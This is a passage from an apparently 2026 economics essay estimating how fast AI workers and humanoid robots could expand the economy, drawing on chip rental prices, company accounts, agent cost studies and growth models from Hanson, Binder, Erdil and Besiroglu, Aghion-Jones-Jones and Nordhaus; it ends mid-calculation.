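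The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into strong, slow movement at a joint. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is 30 times 2025 production but far too few to replace most manual workers. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, since making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or nanometre precision.

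If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Applying wartime growth rates alone gives 10 to 30 million, so accounting for factories and parts lowers the estimate considerably. Ten million robots working around the clock could work as many hours as about 40 million people.

These estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build more robots. So they describe the start of a takeoff better than they describe the self-copying economy that Binder models. Even so, they imply growth of several hundredfold in five years, from a very small base.

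### Outside money

Finance could limit the expansion before any of these physical shortages do. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion of revenue and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). So the company can't yet pay for its growth from a surplus and needs money from investors, lenders or partners. The loss doesn't show that its AI systems cost more to run than they earn, because much of a developer's spending goes on research and training.

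By contrast, TSMC, one of its suppliers, could pay for its own expansion. In the second quarter it generated 783 billion Taiwan dollars in cash from its operations and spent 496 billion on new capacity. But TSMC decides how much to build based on what its customers, and their customers, expect to need. If investors stopped funding AI companies, it would still have the cash for new factories but much less reason to build them.

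Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. The main index of American chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. A company whose share price falls by a quarter has to issue a third more shares to raise the same sum.

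That makes expansion more expensive, but it doesn't yet show that expansion has slowed. ASML and TSMC gave their strong October forecasts before most of the decline, and factories already under construction will probably open anyway. A lasting loss of confidence would reduce capacity more around the end of the decade, because companies would cancel projects they hadn't started.

Borrowing against chips also ties finance to hardware prices. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan, which it repays in equal parts over four years. After one year, it owes $60 million. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are then worth $70 million, which still covers the debt. If they lose half their value each year, they are worth $50 million, which does not.

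A lender who expected the faster decline and wanted the chips to always be worth at least as much as the debt would lend at most $50 million on the same purchase. The company's $20 million would then buy $40 million of chips instead of $100 million. Rapid hardware progress therefore makes each AI worker cheaper but its hardware worse collateral. If progress slowed, or if a shortage kept old chips valuable, lenders could safely lend more.

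Outside money matters most before AI workers can pay for themselves. If an AI worker earned back its cost within weeks, as Binder estimates for a fully capable one, owners could fund rapid growth from earnings alone, and investors would have little reason to hold back. Factories, chips and grid connections would still be scarce, and more so if a loss of confidence a few years earlier had stopped companies from building them.

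## What an AI worker costs and earns in 2026

Binder estimates that servers earn back their price within weeks. The estimate is based on an eight-chip server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. The server can perform 30 × 10^15 operations per second, 30 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain, so in principle it could do the work of 30 people at a time. An employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and a server can run for nearly all of them, so one server could replace about 130 employees.

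At $30 an hour, 130 employees earn $7.8 million a year, so a $425,000 server would pay for itself in 0.054 years, or 20 days. Binder gives a payback time of about a week, which would require the employees to earn $85 an hour ($22 million a year in total) or the server to cost only $150,000. The discrepancy doesn't affect Binder's growth rates, because the input-output model uses a wage of $70,000 a year, which gives a payback time of 17 days.

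The chips' real speed matters more. The 30 × 10^15 figure is a peak that ordinary programs don't reach, and at the 40% of peak that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, 20 days becomes 50. That would still allow extremely fast growth. But the calculation applies only to AI that can do everything those 130 employees do, and AI in 2026 can't. The price people pay to use the chips is a better guide to what the chips earn now.

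### What chips earn in rent

Nvidia's B200 chip rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn, a platform for trading compute, on 7 September 2026 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Eight B200s rented out all year at that price would bring in $473,000, about a sixteenth of what the 130 employees earn. That income would cover the price of a $425,000 server in just under eleven months.

Eleven months is too short a payback time for a B200 server, though, because Binder's $425,000 is for a server with the older H100 chip. H100s rented for $3.28 an hour, so eight of them would bring in $230,000 a year and pay for their server in 22 months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a guide to the cost of newer equipment in October, when he said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). At that price, the 12 kilowatts that Binder's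 server draws would cost $600,000, and eight B200s would take about 15 months to pay for themselves. A B200 server draws more power than that, so it probably costs more.

Operating costs make little difference. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the capital cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year, or about 2.4% of the capital cost. At that ratio, Binder's server costs about $10,000 a year to run.

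The table applies the reinvestment formula to several rents. It uses Binder's $425,000 throughout, which makes the B200 look better than it is, and assumes that a fifth of the hardware goes out of use each year. The lower rents predate this year's rise. In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported that B200 rents were rising from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour, and that one-year contracts for H100s had risen from $1.70 to $2.35.

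| Source of earnings | Payback time | Growth if owners reinvest half | Growth if owners reinvest everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of 130 employees | 20 days | 900% | 1,800% |
| B200 at $6.75, full use | 11 months | 34% | 89% |
| B200 at $6.75, 80% use | 14 months | 23% | 67% |
| B200 at $2.63, full use | 29 months | 1% | 21% |
| B200 at $2.63, 80% use | 37 months | −4% | 12% |
| H100 at $3.28, full use | 23 months | 6% | 32% |
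| H100 at $3.28, 80% use | 29 months | 1% | 21% |
| H100 at $1.70, full use | 47 months | −7% | 6% |

An owner of B200s who kept the chips 80% busy and reinvested half the surplus could double the number of chips in about three years at the September rent, but at the earlier rent couldn't replace the hardware that went out of use. If chips last three years instead of five, every growth rate in the table falls by 13 percentage points.

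Rents are uncertain because indexes measure different things. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with the median advertised price, at $3.53. Advertised prices can be higher than what customers pay. At $2.74 and full use, an H100 server takes 28 months to pay for itself. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied B200 rent of $9.52 an hour in late November. At that rent, a $425,000 server would pay for itself in eight months and a $600,000 server in eleven.

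### Why old chips became more expensive to rent

A chip normally earns less each year as better ones come out. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet its rental price on Ornn rose 22% in the month to 7 September. 정 attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which led companies to return to the H100. The shortage was already severe in June, when 中财网 reported that providers had sold out of chips to rent on demand and that an order for 1,000 chips took 12 to 15 months to arrive.

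Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Agents use many tokens because they work through long tasks in many steps. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a reason why old chips in particular have kept their value. People can run open-weight models on any hardware they can rent, so they don't always need the newest chips, and the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

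The rise in rents shows that demand for H100s at about $3 an hour exceeded supply, but not that an H100 can do a person's job. On Binder's assumptions, one H100 does the work of nearly four people at a time, which is worth about $110 an hour at a wage of $30. If employers could get that much from a chip, they would bid the rent up to many times $3.28. The low rent is therefore fairly strong evidence that AI on one H100 did far less paid work in 2026 than Binder's assumptions imply.

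Some of the gap could have other causes. Employers need time to reorganise work around AI, and some of the benefit goes to customers instead of chip owners. A law firm that pays $5 for research worth $30 gains $25, but it will probably pass that on to its partners or clients. Rent is therefore a poor measure of AI's total value, but a better measure of how much money reaches the people who buy chips.

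### Why a scarcity price would not last

Rents are high because chipmakers can't expand quickly, so it would be a mistake to project rapid growth by assuming that September's rents will last. If owners could double the number of chips every nine months, as the 89% in the table implies, the shortage that keeps rents high would soon end.

Long contracts pay less per year than short ones, which suggests that the market expects rental prices to fall. Huang's figure for revenue is $40 billion a year per gigawatt, or $40 million per megawatt. Cape Fear Advisors find that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, earns about that much on contracts of three to six months. Some three-year contracts pay a little over $20 million per megawatt a year, and five-year contracts pay $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At Huang's building cost, payback takes 15 months at the short-term price but between 2.7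 and 5.2 years at the five-year prices. After running costs and the usual 20% depreciation, an owner who reinvested the whole surplus from a five-year contract would grow their capital by between −2% and 16% a year.

Suppose rents start at $40 million a year and a five-year contract pays the average of the rents that both sides expect over its term. They then expect rents to fall by 30% to 55% a year. Better hardware could explain the smaller fall, since the price of a given amount of computing has recently fallen by about a third each year. The larger fall would also require the shortage to ease. This estimate overstates the expected decline if sellers accept a lower price in return for a guaranteed income, or if they signed before rents rose.

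Hanson's rule for when to buy a computer gives a rough estimate of where rents would settle. If interest is 5% and hardware prices fall at a continuous rate of 40% a year, a $600,000 server has to earn $270,000 a year plus running costs, or about $4 per chip-hour at full use. While B200s rent for more than that, investors gain by adding servers, which pushes the rent down. At $4 an hour, the server would earn back its price in a little over two years, and the rent would fall further as new hardware became cheaper.

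AI companies may also have to cut their prices. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices if only a fifth of their compute went to paying customers. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would then have to fall by 60% to 80%, unless companies left chips idle or used them for research.

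Rents may already have started to fall. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had appeared within a few weeks. But in the week to 28 November, the B200's implied rent rose 4.7% while the newer B300's fell 5.7%, and a few weeks is too short to tell whether the shortage has ended.

### How much compute one job takes

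The biggest uncertainty in the wage calculation is how much compute an AI needs to do one person's job. At ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, Binder's server replaces 13 employees and takes almost seven months to pay for itself. At a hundred times, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, it replaces 1.3 employees and takes more than six years to pay for itself. In that case, an owner who reinvested half the surplus would have 12% fewer AI workers each year.

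Counting the agents that real chips can run avoids having to compare computers with brains. Li and Bye start from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make, and multiply the number of chips by how many sessions of a leading model each can run at once. They estimate that the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents by the end of 2027. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

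The number of agents therefore varies almost 60-fold with the choice of model and the efficiency of the chips. Employers may not be able to use the cheaper model for every job, and an agent can produce much more or much less in an hour than a person. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million digital employees, but suggests that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. It projects that they would be no faster than people at tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software, partly because agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The estimate dates from March 2026 and leaves out the chips due by the end of 2027, so it isn't directly comparable with Li and Bye's.

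Agents' compute needs are also falling. The growth figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that the same kind of agent needed about 43% less raw compute at the end of the year than at the start. An estimate of compute per worker therefore usually soon becomes too high for the same work. Harder jobs, however, may need larger models, which use more compute.

### Agents and people on the same work

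AI companies' own use of agents shows what AI work costs at current prices. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, according to Fortune (2026). By November the median researcher used $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase is broadly in line with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

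At $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the total is $600,000 a year for each researcher. At September rents, $2,400 would pay for about 15 B200s for 24 hours. On Binder's assumptions, that many chips could do the work of more than 50 people at once, but OpenAI still employs the researcher. The comparison overstates how much hardware the researcher's agents use, because list prices also have to cover OpenAI's profit and research. Even if the agents needed only a fifth as many chips, they would still use far more compute than Carlsmith's estimate for one brain.

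eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which means 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours a researcher works. Dividing the $600 from August by 24.8 gives about $24 per agent-hour. This is rough, since the $600 and the 3.1 may not describe the same researchers, but it is close to the $30 that Binder uses for human labour. Agents can do some work much faster than people, so the cost of a finished task matters more than the cost per hour.

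The cost of a finished task depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A person who earns $150 an hour takes three hours to do a task, so the labor costs $450. An agent's attempt costs $50, plus $75 for the half hour the person spends checking the result. When the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch.

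| Agent's success rate | Average cost per task | Change from human work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $463 | 3% more |
| 46% | $368 | 18% less |
| 79% | $220 | 51% less |

At a 25% success rate, even free computation would save only 8%, because people would still spend much of their time checking and redoing the work. Cheaper hardware would help much less than a more reliable agent. This is a reason to doubt that in 2026 we can add AI workers just by buying more chips.

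METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the costs of human and agent work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to shorten the training time by 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, and their cost included the experiments they ran, which made up most of the total.

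GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent improvements disappeared when METR measured the results again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did shorten the training time, and with small budgets they achieved more per dollar than people. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. For the agents it tested, the horizon was between zero and $3,000. With a larger budget, a person would have achieved more.

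Agents fell behind because they ran out of improvements they knew how to find. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain if both runs find the same improvements. For a company that wants to add more AI workers, this overlap matters more than the cost of the first worker. However, METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, and it measured only agents working alone. A person working with an agent might do better than either alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the horizon is probably longer now.

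### What company accounts reveal

OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 covered slightly less than half of its costs of about $20.9 billion. The reinvestment formula, however, uses the surplus left after the cost of serving customers, which depends on how OpenAI's costs divide between serving customers and developing new models.

If serving customers accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's costs, or $5.2 billion, the company earned a surplus of $4.8 billion on serving them. A year of surpluses at that rate would pay for half a gigawatt of data centres at Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion a gigawatt. If serving customers accounted for half the costs, there was no surplus.

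OpenAI couldn't stop its research and spend the surplus on chips, because customers would move to rivals with better models. Research works like a running cost as long as competition forces companies to keep developing models. It could become a smaller part of each AI worker's cost if the number of paying customers grew faster than the research budget.

OpenAI's revenue hadn't clearly outgrown its spending on compute by the autumn. Its revenue had almost tripled in a year, but Epoch AI finds that its compute spending was also growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If that growth continues and Anthropic's revenue grows fivefold a year, the rate Li and Bye use for the leading developers, its revenue per dollar of compute will rise by a quarter each year.

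One company's accounts also leave out profits elsewhere in the industry. Part of what AI companies pay for chips is Nvidia's profit, which Nvidia can invest. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from one of its own chips as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays no such margin to an outside designer. The eight H100s in Binder's server cost about $208,000 at 2025 prices. If that price were divided by 2.5, the whole server would cost $300,000 and, at the September rent, would pay for itself in 16 months instead of 23.

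Even so, the largest buyers were close to spending everything they earned. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies have been paying for AI hardware largely with cash from older businesses such as advertising, software and online shopping.

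## Whether returns shrink as AI workers multiply

Chips earn their 2026 rents while AI workers are still scarce. Reinvestment can keep up its pace only if the billionth AI worker earns about as much as the first. Growth models differ on whether it would, which is the main reason respectable models give different results for growth at fixed hardware prices.

### One price rise in three models

Suppose hardware prices stay fixed, but an AI worker costs ten times as much as expected. The table shows yearly growth before and after accounting for the higher cost in three of the models described earlier.

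| Model | Expected cost | Ten times the cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 4.3% | 4.3% | Some input is in fixed supply |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% | 6% | AI workers always get the same share of investment |
| Binder | 56% | 33% | Industries need inputs in fixed proportions, and compute is a small cost |

Erdil and Besiroglu's figures assume that people save 20% of output. Binder's figures are for current factory use and don't account for depletion, delays or consumption. They assume that robot bodies are ten times as expensive too.

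If computers cost ten times as much in Hanson's model, people stop adding machines sooner, leaving the economy about one-fifteenth the size it would otherwise be. After that, the economy grows only as better technology makes more machines worth having, and computer prices don't affect how fast technology improves.

Erdil and Besiroglu's model has no fixed input, but 70 cents of each dollar of capital always goes into AI workers. If each worker costs ten times as much, that money buys a tenth as many, and growth falls to about a fifth of what it was.

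The cost of robots and compute matters less in Binder's model because they are such a small part of what industry needs, even though industries in the model can't cut back on labour when it gets expensive. Dividing 1 by the growth rate gives roughly the number of years the economy's capital takes to reproduce itself. With free labour this is 1.64 years, and robots and compute add only about 0.15. Making them ten times as expensive brings the total to about 3.1 years, or growth of 32% a year, close to Binder's own result.

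If the pattern continued, another tenfold increase would bring the total to 16 years and growth to 6%, or less after allowing for wear on the extra machines. Compute would no longer be a small cost, and the second increase would cut growth to about a fifth, as it does for Erdil and Besiroglu. Binder wrote in August 2026 that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of two-fifths. Replying to a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepted that compute costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, but expected the cost of running AI to fall soon.

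### How much a fixed input matters

If hardware prices stay constant, Hanson's formula reduces to the rate of general technical progress, which he puts at 1% a year, divided by the weight of the inputs the economy can't build.

| Weight of fixed inputs | Steady growth | Fall in an AI worker's earnings per doubling | Expansion before growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 4.3% | 15% | 8-fold |
| 0.10 | 10% | 7% | 110-fold |
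| 0.05 | 20% | 3% | 12,000-fold |
| 0 | formula no longer applies | none | no limit |

In the last two columns, technology stays constant and all other capital doubles along with the AI workers. The expansion is calculated for the hypothetical AI worker introduced at the start, which costs $100,000 to equip. It stops once each worker's yearly earnings fall from $80,000 to $50,000, which takes three doublings with a fixed weight of 0.23 and almost fourteen with 0.05.

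Cheaper hardware allows more growth even when returns shrink quickly. If the same worker cost $50,000 to equip, growth would continue until earnings fell to $30,000, and with a fixed weight of 0.23 the number of AI workers could rise 71-fold instead of eightfold. The level of hardware costs therefore affects how long a boom lasts, even in a model where it doesn't affect long-run growth.

If the weight is zero, earnings per AI worker don't fall as AI workers multiply, and saving and the cost of an AI worker determine the growth rate, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Any technical progress then makes growth accelerate.

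AI labour need not become cheap just because there is a lot of it. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, and returns are constant, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. AI workers' earnings would fall permanently only if they ran short of something that nobody could make more of. Their earnings would fall temporarily if chips multiplied faster than the machines and buildings that AI workers use.

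The weight of fixed inputs is probably well below Hanson's 0.23. He chose his other exponents as lower bounds on each input's share of income, so the 0.23 left over is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no clear upward trend. In their version of the model, with a 5% share and technology improving 1% a year, full automation raises steady growth from about 1.5% to 20%.

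But the formula keeps that weight constant no matter how scarce land becomes. If machines are a poor substitute for the fixed input, its owners can charge more and more as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek note that the fixed input's share would then approach 100% of output, and growth would stall. A 5% share today therefore suggests that returns will shrink little over the first few doublings of the number of machines, but it is much weaker evidence about the tenth.

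The assumption of 1% technical progress works in the opposite direction. An economy with billions of AI workers could put many of them into research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that research effort growing 10% a year has raised American productivity by about 3% a year. On that estimate, once AI also does the research, growth accelerates if the inputs the economy can build have a combined weight above 0.68. In Hanson's model their combined weight is 0.77. His 4.3% therefore requires both that something is in short supply and that AI researchers make little difference to the pace of technology.

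### Land, energy and minerals

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the built-up area grew in step with output, an economy growing 30% a year would fill the rest in 16 years. Land would limit growth sooner than that, because people also need farmland, but there would still be room for a long boom. They consider it unlikely that fixed resources would prevent 30% growth altogether.

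Minerals become more expensive before they run out. With factories at the emergency level, growth in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would fall only from 79% to 75% if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital to produce the same amount of metal. The same increase for oil and gas would cut growth to 23%. A reader of the post calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, although manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose.

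In the series' fourth part, *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. It compares industries by how long their capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything their suppliers use. The whole economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry allows. But people can build more power stations, unlike land, so a slow energy industry lowers the growth rate from the start without making it fall further each year.

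### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour could become the scarce input if AI can do almost every job but not all of them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of the combine harvester, which replaces dozens of farm workers. As food became cheap to produce, people didn't spend most of their income on vast amounts of it. Farming shrank as a share of the economy, and growth came to depend on activities that were harder to improve, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease.

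Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build a model around this idea. Machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and a large supply of one task is a poor replacement for another. Output is

**Y = A·[(1 − u)^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + u^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

where

- u is the share of tasks that only people can do,
- K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers,
- ρ is a negative number, further below zero the harder it is to replace one task with another.

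Because ρ is negative, the machine term shrinks towards zero as K grows. Output then depends almost entirely on the human tasks, and people can charge a lot for doing them. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, but producing more of the automated goods lowers their price and reduces that share.

In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth stays steady as the economy approaches full automation. Machines' share of income levels off at about one-third, and people keep earning the other two-thirds even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

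This result depends on automation never finishing. Suppose that tasks can't replace one another and machines are plentiful. Output is then inversely proportional to u, the share of tasks that humans still do. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year forever. If they instead take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth speeds up. Cutting the human share from 50% to 49% raises output by about 2%, but cutting it from 2% to 1% doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect growth to be slow at first and very fast near the end, provided that AI can eventually do every task.

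Recent papers by growth economists also differ over the ease of substitution. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026) puts the threshold for explosive growth at automating only 13% of tasks. That calculation assumes no bottlenecks, and the article warns that with them automation would cause "endogenous dampening". Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that capital can drive growth without new technology even if machines aren't perfect replacements for people. Machines do have to be better replacements than they are now. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch to an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. Growth from capital alone requires an elasticity above 1, and perhaps well above it, while Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between labour and capital at no more than 1.

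### Can freed workers do the remaining tasks?

Binder's reply to the bottleneck argument was that freed workers could do the one task in 20 that AI can't, until production had grown 20-fold. A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu makes it possible to test this. If machines can supply automated tasks in unlimited amounts and everybody moves to the human ones, output can rise by at most a factor of

**(1/u)^(1/(1 − σ))**

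where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. A value of zero means that production needs every task in fixed proportion.

| Tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Binder's 20-fold limit assumes σ = 0, so it is a cautious estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States, which would put the limit above 200-fold. Tasks may be harder to substitute for one another than capital and labour are. For example, an operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, however cheap one of them becomes.

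The larger figures also depend on an enormous supply of machines. If AI added only nine times as much work as people already do on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

The reply is weaker on whether workers can move. When σ is zero, the whole 20-fold gain comes from moving people to the remaining task. If one in ten of the released workers could learn that task, the share of the workforce doing it would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and output could grow at most 2.9-fold. An economy that doubled every year would take more than four years to grow 20-fold but would reach this lower limit in about 18 months, and few people could retrain for a specialised profession in that time.

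Binder also expects AI to have learned the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. That is plausible if the bottleneck is a skill AI hasn't mastered yet, but less so if people keep a task because the law requires a human or customers prefer one.

Many of these protected tasks may not matter for growth in machinery, though. Binder argues that an economy can build factories and power stations without automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar economy, in which machines build more machines unaided but people still help to produce consumer goods. If machines have a weight of one-third in making those goods, and their number grows 60% a year, consumption grows 20% a year. Fewer tasks, such as maintaining chipmaking equipment or approving a grid connection, could slow the growth of machinery.

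### The return on the worst investment

Hanson made a related argument about investment in 1998. Fast growth requires high returns, and he argued that the return that matters is the one on the least profitable project investors still fund. Investors race to start a promising project as soon as it offers a competitive return, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more profitable might therefore not raise growth at all.

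His equations use the rule for investors' returns mentioned earlier, 3% plus the growth of consumption per person. Population grows 1.4% a year, and investors receive half of the benefit from a project, while the rest goes to others who copy or use the results. With s for the share of capital that goes into making more capital, the total return on the worst project has to be

**(3% − 1.4%)/(0.5 − s)**

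and total consumption grows at s times that return. In the table, the 34% row is Hanson's estimate for 1995, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Share of capital making more capital | Total return on the worst project | Investors' return | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 14% |
| 48% | 80% | 40% | 38% |

These shares are higher than ordinary savings rates because they include training and education. Raising growth from 14% to 38% takes hardly any extra saving, but the return on the worst project has to rise from 32% to 80%. So as returns rise, the limit on growth shifts from people's willingness to save to the supply of good projects.

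Hanson doubted that any single technology could raise returns so widely, because most projects need many inputs and improving one helps only until another runs short. He wrote that even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because consumers paid mostly for delivery. Based on past trends, he expected the switch to fast growth in about 150 years.

AI that could do all human work might be the exception, because nearly every project needs labour. AI that could write software but not install an electrical transformer would barely change the returns on many projects. Hanson's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that partial automation would cause explosive growth, but it gives little reason to doubt fast growth after full automation.

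### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in American data. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. In his model, growth gets that fast only if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. If they can't, better computers eventually stop making any difference. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that improved 10% a year, growth took off after about 70 years.

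He applied six tests, mostly to data ending between 2012 and 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of them and adds other indicators, with results updated in July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped; hard to measure |
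| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Dropped; could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped; hard to measure |

Even the two positive results pointed to a distant date. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would take until around 2100 to reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in the simulation. Nordhaus also found that consumers were moving their spending slightly away from goods with rapidly falling prices, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

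Of the Stanford lab's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall. The "strong" label is generous, because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so the continuation of an older trend can count as strong evidence. Capital's share of income, for example, was already rising in the 1990s.

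Estimates of American productivity growth in 2025 conflict. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Both figures measure output per hour of work, which can rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity, which excludes this effect, rose only 0.8%, according to preliminary figures in Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*.

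These figures are good evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by mid-2026, but we can infer little from them about what would happen after full automation, because nearly all the data come from an economy in which people do most of the work. If growth comes mainly from automating the last few tasks, productivity could look ordinary until shortly before it rose sharply.

One of the lab's new indicators relates more directly to whether machines can multiply by themselves. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines made more machines without any human help, the figure would be 100%. For electronics, it has been flat or falling slightly.

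## What a halt in hardware progress would do before and after AI can replace workers

A halt in hardware progress would directly stop only the growth in computing power per dollar. How much this would slow takeoff depends on how much of the recent growth in compute came from higher spending, and on whether AI can already replace workers when the halt comes.

### How much of the growth came from spending

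Epoch AI's series on AI chips gives quarterly spending on each type of chip since 2023, and each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. Multiplying the two for each chip and adding the results gives the compute sold. In the last quarter of 2023, for example, buyers spent $13.4 billion on H100s (relative performance per dollar of 0.82), $0.2 billion on older A100s (0.65) and $2 billion on other chips (1.43), for a total of 13.9 units of compute. One unit is the compute that $1 billion would buy in H100s at their 2025 price.

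| Fourth quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.5 billion | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.29 | 49.6 |
| 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 139.8 |

Compute sold therefore grew 3.57-fold in 2024, because spending rose 2.48-fold and performance per dollar 1.44-fold. In 2025 it grew 2.82-fold, with spending up 1.56-fold and performance per dollar up 1.81-fold. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so they give spending's share of each year's growth:

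- 2024: ln 2.48 / ln 3.57 = 0.909/1.274 = 71%
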